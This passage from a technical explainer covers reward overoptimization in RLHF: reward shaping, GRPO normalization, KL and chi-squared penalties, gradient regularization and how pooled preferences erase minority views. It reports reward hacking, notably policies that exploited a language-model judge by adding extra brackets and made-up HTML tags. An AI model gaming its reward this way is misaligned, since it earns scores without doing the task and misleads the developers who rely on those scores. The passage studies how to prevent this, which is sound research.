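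The sigmoid should level off at high scores because the reward model is less reliable there. The model's predicted probability that a response beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 80%, but less closely above that. With the sigmoid, the policy gains little reward from pushing scores into this range. Without centring, a prompt's scores can all lie where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and Fu and colleagues found that the uncentred version did substantially worse. A single reference response was enough to fix this.

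Fu and colleagues emphasize another mechanism. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards make its predictions unstable. When they trained Gemma2-9B with PPO on a different dataset, the win rate fell to zero with unshaped scores but held up with the sigmoid. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B, unshaped scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% compared with 81%.

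Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons from training with the sigmoid. They preferred the trained policy about 71% of the time, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the judge for that part of the study. This supports the judge's verdicts, but it doesn't compare the sigmoid with anything else. Fu and colleagues also found that the sigmoid improved the best checkpoint only a little. It mainly made good performance last longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

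### Normalization within each group

GRPO's normalization may also explain the smaller benefit. Standard GRPO subtracts a group's mean score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any uniform rescaling, so a transformation can affect only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a group.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* links low reward variance to weak gradients, so dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores makes some rewards easier to optimize. But the division also discards the overall strength of people's preferences. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 produce the same training signal as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference remains. With larger groups, the division can change the policy that training settles on.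 In that paper's analysis of a bonus for diverse answers, the division changed an answer's final probability by up to 0.19.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that as a policy concentrates on one response, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty counts for less relative to the reward. In the three-response example with β = 1, very large groups and the usual penalty, C's probability settles at 0.45, compared with 0.34 without the division. It also settles at 0.45 if people barely prefer one response to another, with human rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Without the division, it would stay at about 0.10 in that case.

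For rewards that are either 0 or 1, the effect has an exact description. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that with large groups and no clipping, GRPO maximizes

2 · arcsin(√ρ)

instead of the success rate ρ. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is √(ρ(1 − ρ)), so the division multiplies the gradient of ρ by 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is the derivative of that function. A one-point improvement in success rate counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%. It also counts five times as much at 99%, where developers may have little reason to want it.

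In small groups the distortion is limited. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, normalization changes the relative weight of different groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The distortion can be much larger when rewards average many people's votes. If one response in a group matches an item that 1 of 40 people named, and the others match nothing, that response gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. In one run with such rewards, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Training with an added control on length was stable, so this is a worst case.

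Noise is a more general problem, since the division can enlarge random errors as any other rescaling does. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect with a Bradley-Terry reward and found that removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

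Dropping the division by the standard deviation is simple. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as what distinguishes Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. Of the two operations, only the division changes the objective.

### Threshold rewards

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the earlier proof. They fix β and require every reward to lie between 0 and B. Under these conditions, the reward that leads to the highest mean human reward is a threshold:

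- responses that people value above the threshold get B,
- responses below it get 0.

The proof looks at how the policy's mean human reward changes when the reward for one response y rises slightly. The rate of change is

(1/β) · π(y) · (human reward of y − mean human reward).

This is positive for every response whose human reward is above the policy's mean and negative for every response below it. The developer should therefore raise the score to the maximum for responses above the mean and lower it to zero for those below. The threshold equals the mean human reward of the resulting policy.

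In the three-response example with β = 1 and B = 2, that mean is 1.08, between the human rewards of B and C. The best reward is therefore (0, 0, 2), which gives a mean human reward of 1.08, compared with 1.06 for the human rewards. But it also raises the KL divergence from 0.30 to 0.41. At that divergence, which developers can reach by lowering β to about 0.86, the human rewards give about 1.17, so the threshold does better only when β is fixed, as it is in the theorem.

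Wang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model that gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, replacing these rewards with 0 and 3 raises the neutral answer's probability from 23% to 69%. With two answers, however, the rewards affect the policy only through their difference divided by β, so the user's own rewards produce the same policy when β is one third.

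Limiting the range of rewards to B ensures that training changes the relative probability of any two responses by a factor of at most e^(B/β), which is 7.4 in the three-response example. Training on the human rewards at β = 0.86 raises the probability of C relative to A by a factor of about 10. A threshold is therefore best for limiting the largest such change, while the human rewards are best for limiting the average KL divergence.

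The range limit also protects against extreme errors such as D's score of 10. It doesn't help when a response with an ordinary score is overrated, and a threshold can then make the result worse. If C is convincing but wrong, the scores (0, 0, 2) lead to a mean human reward of 0.18 at β = 1, compared with 0.38 for the original scores and 0.30 for the reference policy.

In practice, Wang and colleagues use a smoother version,

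B · σ(α · (r − m)),

where m is the threshold for the prompt, usually estimated from ten samples, and α controls how sharp the transition is. They tested it with decoding methods that leave the language model's weights unchanged and use the reward to choose each next token. In all six tests, the average reward was higher than with unshaped scores. It rose from 3.23 to 3.33 in one and from 1.87 to 2.04 in another. On one test where unshaped scores gave 3.26, simple capping gave 3.29, a threshold at the average sampled reward gave 3.30, and the full method gave 3.40.

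These comparisons don't hold KL divergence equal across methods. Wang and colleagues chose the reward strength, 1/β, that worked best with unshaped scores and used it for every method. With their best settings for B and α, an extra point of original reward near the threshold adds about four or five points to the shaped reward, which gives the model a much stronger incentive to improve there. Some of the gain could come simply from stronger optimization.

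Increasing the strength of unshaped scores raised the average reward, but GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as the unaligned model's less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward at 2 prevented this decline. The smooth threshold also did better when a different reward model scored the answers, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. The gain was smallest where the two reward models disagreed on 40% of pairs. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers as equal to or better than those from unshaped scores in about 67% of comparisons, but this includes ties, so the method won less often than that.

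### Partial credit for code

Reshaping can also make a reward smoother without improving the result. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems with time and memory limits. It trained separate policies with different rewards, which ranged from requiring programs to pass only small tests to requiring them to pass progressively larger ones too. On hard problems, stricter tests led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

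They then tried partial credit. Instead of all or nothing, a program earned one sixth of a point for each of six increasingly strict sets of tests that it passed. A slow program that failed only the largest tests now earned 5/6 instead of 0. This reward is exactly the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards. Under a KL penalty, averaging the rewards produces the normalized geometric mean of the six optimal policies,

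π_shaped ∝ (π₁ · π₂ · … · π₆)^(1/6),

because each reward appears in an exponent. Partial credit therefore blends policies that the original rewards already produce.

The trained policy stayed on the same trade-off curve between slow programs and wrong ones. Its reward signal was smoother, but it solved no more problems in the end. A continuous version, which gave a program more credit the larger the first test it failed, did slightly worse. The geometric-mean argument explains the result only loosely, since the training used Dr. GRPO without a KL penalty.

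Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shaped rewards didn't help because they never show why a program failed. They tested this by giving the model its failed programs and statistics on the errors, then training it to fix the programs. On the full benchmark, it solved 62.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 61.2% for a model that got the same number of extra attempts without this information. On hard problems, the two were almost equal, at 30.9% and 30.8%.

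## Penalties that keep the policy near its starting point

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and restrain the policy instead, usually with a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the reward model's score is applied once, at the end of a response, while the penalty applies to every token. The penalty for each token is β · log(π/π_ref), which is positive if the policy assigns the token a higher probability than the reference policy does.

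### What the penalty protects and what it adds

The penalty keeps the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as penalizing increases in the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

The penalty also adds preferences of its own. The optimizer no longer maximizes the average of r, but the average of

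r − β · log(π/π_ref) = r + β · log π_ref − β · log π.

The term β · log π_ref favors responses that the reference policy was already likely to give, and −β · log π favors variety. Neither term comes from the labelers. In the three-response example with β = 1, adding log π_ref changes the human rewards for A, B and C from 0, 1 and 2 to −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30. B then scores higher than C even though people prefer C, and this happens whenever β is above 0.91.

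This pull towards the reference policy can be useful because that policy has learned grammar, facts and the usual form of an answer, much of which a reward model may have missed. But the reference policy also produces bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a KL penalty forces a trade-off between maximizing the penalized reward and making bad outputs rare. Suppose A is the bad output. The optimum at β = 1 still produces it 28% of the time. The best policy that never produces A has a mean human reward of 1.48 instead of 1.06, but its penalized reward is only 0.44 instead of 0.77, because it diverges from the reference policy by 1.03 nats.

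The penalty adds up over tokens, so it also depends on the length of the response. If every token becomes 5% more likely than before, the penalty is about 1β for a 20-token response and about 20β for a 400-token response.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty does not fix the underlying problem. If the proxy is wrong, training still maximizes the wrong objective, only over a smaller set of policies. The paper argues for correcting the reward instead.

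### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, an effect similar to stopping training early.

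The higher proxy reward is expected in theory, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference policy, though it need not have the highest gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

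More recent experiments show a clearer benefit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with Dr. GRPO. They made a single update per batch, so PPO's limit had no effect. For general instructions, they trained reward models on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the results against reference answers. For grade-school math problems, the reward came either from an automatic check of the answer and its format or from a small language model that graded the response with access to the correct answer. The table gives win rates for the instructions and accuracy for the math. The last column shows an alternative to the KL penalty, explained below.

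| Task and source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math, automatic check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
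| Math, automatic check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math, language model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math, language model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the instruction experiments, the researchers stopped all the runs early based on the win rate in training, so early stopping can't explain why runs with the KL penalty still scored 4 to 9 points higher than runs without it. The results may differ from the 2022 result because these runs lacked PPO's own restraint on the policy, though the two studies also differ in models, data and tuning.

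The math results suggest that the penalty's value depends on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. With the automatic check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the language model judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

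Penalties remain common where the reward is a learned model, but some developers have dropped them for tasks with rule-based rewards. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these include the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, while Kimi's developers kept the penalty for stability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two other projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without it. One project's developers argued that a large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on math.

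Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. If every stage reached its optimum, the policy after i stages would be

π_ref · exp(i · r/β) / Z,

which is also the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/i. Resetting should therefore be no better than choosing a smaller β. Yet when Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, resets beat every fixed β they tried. They raised the win rate over human-written summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and a fourth gained nothing. Resets were also no better overall than an ordinary penalty in the instruction experiments. Where they do help, the formula for the optimum misses something about how training gets there.

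### Rare responses with extreme scores

A KL penalty discourages large changes in probability, so it can fail if a tiny change produces an enormous proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso show that this risk depends on the tail of the reward model's error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

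If the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any target mean proxy reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. One such policy raises the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t from q to c/t, where c is fixed. Those responses then contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

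Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls roughly as 1/x³. They raise the probability of scores above t to t^(−0.8), which makes the mean grow without limit as t increases. The table works out three cases, and its last column gives the highest mean any policy could reach at the same KL divergence if the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

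| Threshold t | Probability of scores above t before | After | Mean proxy reward | KL (nats) | Limit for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 900,000 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 900 million | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.056 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^(−18) | 0.0016% | 23.8 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

In the last case, the policy behaves differently only about once in 63,000 responses, and the KL penalty is negligible. If the extreme scores come from errors unrelated to quality, those rare responses are no better than average, so people gain nothing.

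Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the optimum under a KL penalty raises mean quality by the variance of quality divided by β, so halving β doubles the gain. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then mean quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. "Light-tailed" must mean here that the tails fall faster than any exponential, because otherwise no optimum exists once β is small enough.

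It also matters whether the reward model's errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the mean. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, nearly all of the very highest scores go to these middling responses. However hard the policy optimizes, mean quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above average.

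The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests, while the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

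They also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the reference policy's log-probability for it was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the mean reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy. At the same divergence, best-of-n could choose among 1.7 million samples. These results are reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

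If the tails are light, it is unclear why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. They also emphasize that their theorem shows only that harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. Capping the reward rules out such policies, but it can do damage where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, once a stock-trading system's losses passed the cap, larger losses would not lower its reward any further.

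### Why a χ² penalty limits the worst case

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of w = π/π_ref, which turns a 5,000-fold increase in a response's probability into just 8.5. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = E[(w − 1)²],

where E averages over the reference policy's responses. In the earlier example of the rare response D, which the reward model wrongly scores at 10, the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1 produces D 51% of the time. Its KL divergence is 4.1 nats, an ordinary figure for RLHF, but its χ² divergence is about 2,560.

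If developers subtract (β/2) · χ² from the reward, the best policy has

w = max(0, (r − c)/β),

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.8, the policy produces D only 0.13% of the time and earns a mean human reward of 1.06, compared with at most 0.82 under a KL penalty.

The χ² divergence also limits how misleading a proxy can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy's errors over the reference policy's responses. Bakshi and Bose prove that for any policy

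|true gain − proxy gain| ≤ σ · √χ².

The difference between the two gains is the average of (w − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean, so the bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For D, σ is 0.1 and √χ² is about 51, so the bound is 5.1, which is also the actual difference. The KL divergence and σ alone give no such bound. For example, the t-distribution in the table has a standard deviation of only 1.7, but the mean proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero.

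Bakshi and Bose sharpened a bound from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which used it to design χPO, a variant of DPO. χPO replaces log w in DPO's loss with w + log w, where w is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks DPO's derivation. If rewards span a range of R, a KL penalty allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to e^(R/β), while χPO's mix of KL and χ² penalties allows a factor of roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 10 and β = 1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

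Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other responses badly. To show why, they give an example in which half of the reference policy's responses are a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers, each making up 1 in 2,000 responses, are worth 1 and 0, and everything else is worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model may confuse them.

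With a KL penalty at β = 0.072, the policy then gives the worthless rare answer half the time and has a mean reward of 0.25. A χ² penalty with β = 0.03 keeps that answer below 1% and the mean near 0.50. In this simple case, a KL penalty with β = 0.145 would reach 0.47, so careful tuning recovers most of the loss. But the paper constructs a harder case in which no value of β works well.

In experiments, the main advantage of χPO was lower sensitivity to poor training settings. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline.

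| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The two methods did equally well at the usual setting, shown in the first row. Only DPO collapsed when the penalty was weak. The same β restrains a policy more under χPO, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of optimization. Still, a developer who chose β badly would have lost much less with χPO.

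In tasks with many steps, small changes to each action can lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* therefore applies the χ² penalty to how often the policy visits each state, and proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward. In its experiments, χ² was less sensitive than KL to the coefficient and often led to higher true reward.

### A rule for when to stop

A χ² penalty doesn't correct errors on common responses. In the example where C is convincing but wrong, mean true reward under this penalty peaks at 0.60 when β = 0.5 and falls towards zero as β shrinks further, so developers still have to decide how far to optimize.

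Bakshi and Bose derive a rule from their bound. For errors with a standard deviation of at most σ, a policy is guaranteed a true gain of

proxy gain − σ · √χ².

They prove that the policy with the largest guarantee is the optimum under a χ² penalty at the β for which

β · √χ² = σ.

If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no policy guarantees a gain, and the best choice is to stay at the reference policy.

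In the same example, σ is 0.60 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.67, so some gain is possible. The rule gives β = 0.44, and the resulting policy answers B 58% of the time and C 42%. The guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.10, and the actual gain is 0.28, from 0.30 to 0.58.

Under this rule, best-of-n can guarantee little. Choosing the best of 256 distinct samples gives √χ² = 16, while the highest of 256 normally distributed scores is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. A gain is therefore guaranteed only if the standard deviation of the errors is less than about 18% of that of the scores.

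Bakshi and Bose tested these ideas on their simulated robots. Searching harder lowered true return by up to 76%, although the reward models still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. The largest drop was on the drawer task with human labels.

The table shows true return under hard search. HalfCheetah and Hopper are walking robots, and their reward models were trained on 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. The reward models for the other tasks were trained on 500 synthetic or 300 human comparisons. The cautious ensemble subtracts one standard deviation from the mean score of five reward models.

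| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate-sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Search with the true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Learned reward, χ² penalty | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
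| Stopping rule, calibrated | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty hardly helped when the penalty was fixed and weak. The two penalties gave similar true returns at equal distances from the starting plans, so in these tasks the amount of search mattered more than the kind of penalty.

The calibrated rule was the safest method, but it needs an estimate of σ. Disagreement among reward models underestimated σ by a factor of up to 2.8, because it doesn't reflect the mistakes they share. Bakshi and Bose instead ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and counted how often the reward model ranked them the same way. From this agreement rate a, they estimate the correlation between learned and true returns as ρ = sin(π(a − ½)), with π ≈ 3.14, and set σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. An agreement rate of two thirds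 gives ρ = 0.5 and a σ of 87% of that standard deviation.

The rule kept 94% of the starting policy's return on the drawer task with synthetic labels and 86% on plate-sliding. When the reward model was trained on human labels, the rule selected no search at all. Limiting search lowers return on tasks where searching helps, such as opening a window.

A deployed robot can't rank plans by true return, so a person would have to rank them. When the person who had labeled the drawer data also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too much on the reward model, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With a second person's rankings, it opened in all 10. Correcting for pairs that the first person had called ties also fixed the problem. Among the other remedies, new labels helped most. Using half of the 500 synthetic labels on the planner's own behavior raised the return under hard search from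 504 to 834.

### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues propose a penalty that doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes

average reward − γ · ‖gradient‖²,

where the gradient measures how strongly the average reward responds to small changes in the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient twice, at the current weights and a small step away. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the responses took 7.4 seconds.

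The penalty steers training towards flat peaks of the proxy reward, where slightly different policies score about the same. On a sharp peak, the proxy gives very different scores to similar responses. People usually judge similar responses similarly, so a sharp peak probably reflects an error in the proxy.

The proof assumes that the policy's actions are continuous numbers with normally distributed noise and that the true reward changes gradually. Neither assumption fits language models well. For example, one wrong digit can ruin a math answer. A proxy can also be wrong across a broad, flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could then lead the policy into the error.

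Gradient regularization still beat the KL penalty in every row of the earlier table, by the widest margins where a language model acted as judge. During training, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge. In a repeat of the instruction experiment with three reward models of different accuracy, gradient regularization's advantage was larger with the weaker models, and reference resets did slightly better with the strongest.

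On harder math problems with automatically checked answers, training without regularization raised accuracy from 46.3% to 54.8%, and training with gradient regularization raised it to 57.6%. Without regularization, the policy kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 but got slightly worse on the hard ones. These experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the advantage holds for much larger models.

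### Imitating preferred responses

In DPO, β is a weak restraint. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, point out that β changes the size of the update from each comparison but not its direction. They add a supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses:

loss = DPO loss − η · β · log π(preferred response).

The imitation term comes from a pessimistic objective, in which an adversary picks a reward model that fits the comparisons well but rates the policy as low as possible relative to the preferred responses. The developer wants the policy that does best against this adversary. Under certain conditions, it doesn't matter which of them chooses first, so the developer can start by finding the best policy for each reward model, using the formula for π*. Substituting that policy into the objective leaves the DPO loss plus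 the imitation term.

In the earlier example, people choose A and B equally often and nobody compares either with C. The DPO loss is the same for the reference policy and a policy that answers C 97% of the time. The imitation loss averages 0.86 for the first policy and 4.26 for the second, so minimizing it prevents the drift towards C. But the imitation loss is lowest when C's probability is zero, even though nobody has judged C to be bad.

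Liu and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 7 billion parameters. The preferred responses kept a notably higher probability than under DPO alone. GPT-4 rated the new policies' responses better than the DPO policies' in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each test used 150 prompts, so chance could explain either result. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The method clearly changes which responses the policy makes more likely, but the evidence that people would like the results better is weak.

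The theory is also disputed. Huang and colleagues show that guarantees for this kind of loss depend on a convexity condition that language models don't meet. They prove that adding a supervised loss to DPO can fail to prevent overoptimization when this condition doesn't hold.

Imitation also pulls the policy towards a fixed level of quality. In the three-response example, if labelers compare pairs of different responses from the reference policy, they prefer A 21% of the time, B 52% and C 28%. A policy that copied these choices would have a mean human reward of 1.07, about the same as the optimum under a KL penalty at β = 1. The imitation term helps a policy that has fallen below that level, but it limits one that could do better by answering C more often.

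## How minority and strong preferences disappear

A policy's mean reward can rise while some of its users get answers they like much less. Suppose 60% of people prefer a concise answer to a detailed one by 2 units, and the other 40% prefer the detailed answer by 4 units. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the first group chooses the concise answer 88% of the time and the second group chooses it 2% of the time. Together they choose it

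0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 54%

of the time, so a reward model trained on their pooled votes scores it 0.14 points higher. But average utility favors the detailed answer, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 units.

This reward model predicts the pooled votes exactly, so it would pass any calibration test on them. Neither more data nor a noise-reducing regularizer would change it. The strength of the minority's preference hardly affects the votes, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 4 units. If the minority preferred the detailed answer by 40 units, the concise answer would still win 53% of the votes.

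Averaging utilities assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. But Bradley-Terry utilities measure how consistently a person chooses, and a consistent chooser may not care more about the result than an erratic one. The calculations below, like most of the theory, still assume that units are comparable across people.

### Pooled votes as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the assistant omit information that a minority badly needs.

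A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting score equal to a response's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. When the logistic loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted wins for each response, summed over all opponents, equal that response's actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response that wins more often overall must have a higher score.

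Borda count can rank answers differently from both the majority and average utility. Suppose everyone votes for the answer they value more, and their values are as follows.

| | Short answer | Full answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of votes won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

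The short answer has the highest average value and beats each of the other two answers by 60% to 40%. But the reward model ranks the full answer first, because the full answer gets 40% of the votes against the short one and all of the votes against the padded one. That gives it an average share of 70%, compared with 60% for the short answer. If labelers never saw the padded answer, the reward model would rank the short one first.

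Labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the majority pretended to prefer the padded answer to the full one, the full answer's share would fall to 40% and the short answer would come first.

Pooling doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, and a technical condition holds. Random lapses of attention may fit this description. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because people disagree far more about that information than about other content. No method can always recover the order of average utilities from votes between responses, even with unlimited data, because each vote records which response a person prefers but not by how much.

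A response's Borda count also equals its average percentile across people's individual rankings, so it gives little weight to extreme preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and each person prefers x to y with probability σ(b · (u(x) − u(y))). The number b sets how reliably votes follow utilities. (The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The results depend on

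D = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

If a person has a 1% chance of choosing the worst possible response over the best, b is 4.6 and D is 2.34. The table gives the distortion with unlimited data.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one vote per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| RLHF or DPO | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with b |

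To prove that no method can guarantee less than D, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose votes split 50–50 on every pair of responses. At b = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's consistent votes for the special response exactly offset the majority's slight lean against it. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from these votes. With several votes per person, a method could in principle use patterns within each person's votes, but RLHF and Nash learning ignore those patterns, so the bound still applies to them.

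Nash learning from human feedback has no reward model. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of the votes, on average, against every other policy within the same KL limit. Those other policies include the one with the highest average utility, which limits how far below that maximum the average utility of Nash learning's policy can be.

RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit if labelers mostly compare responses with one that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those common comparisons even when that means fitting rare ones poorly, so it can rank the remaining responses in the wrong order. The KL limit then mostly confines the policy to those responses. For some ways of choosing the pairs, the distortion is unbounded. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when the pairs come from the reference policy.

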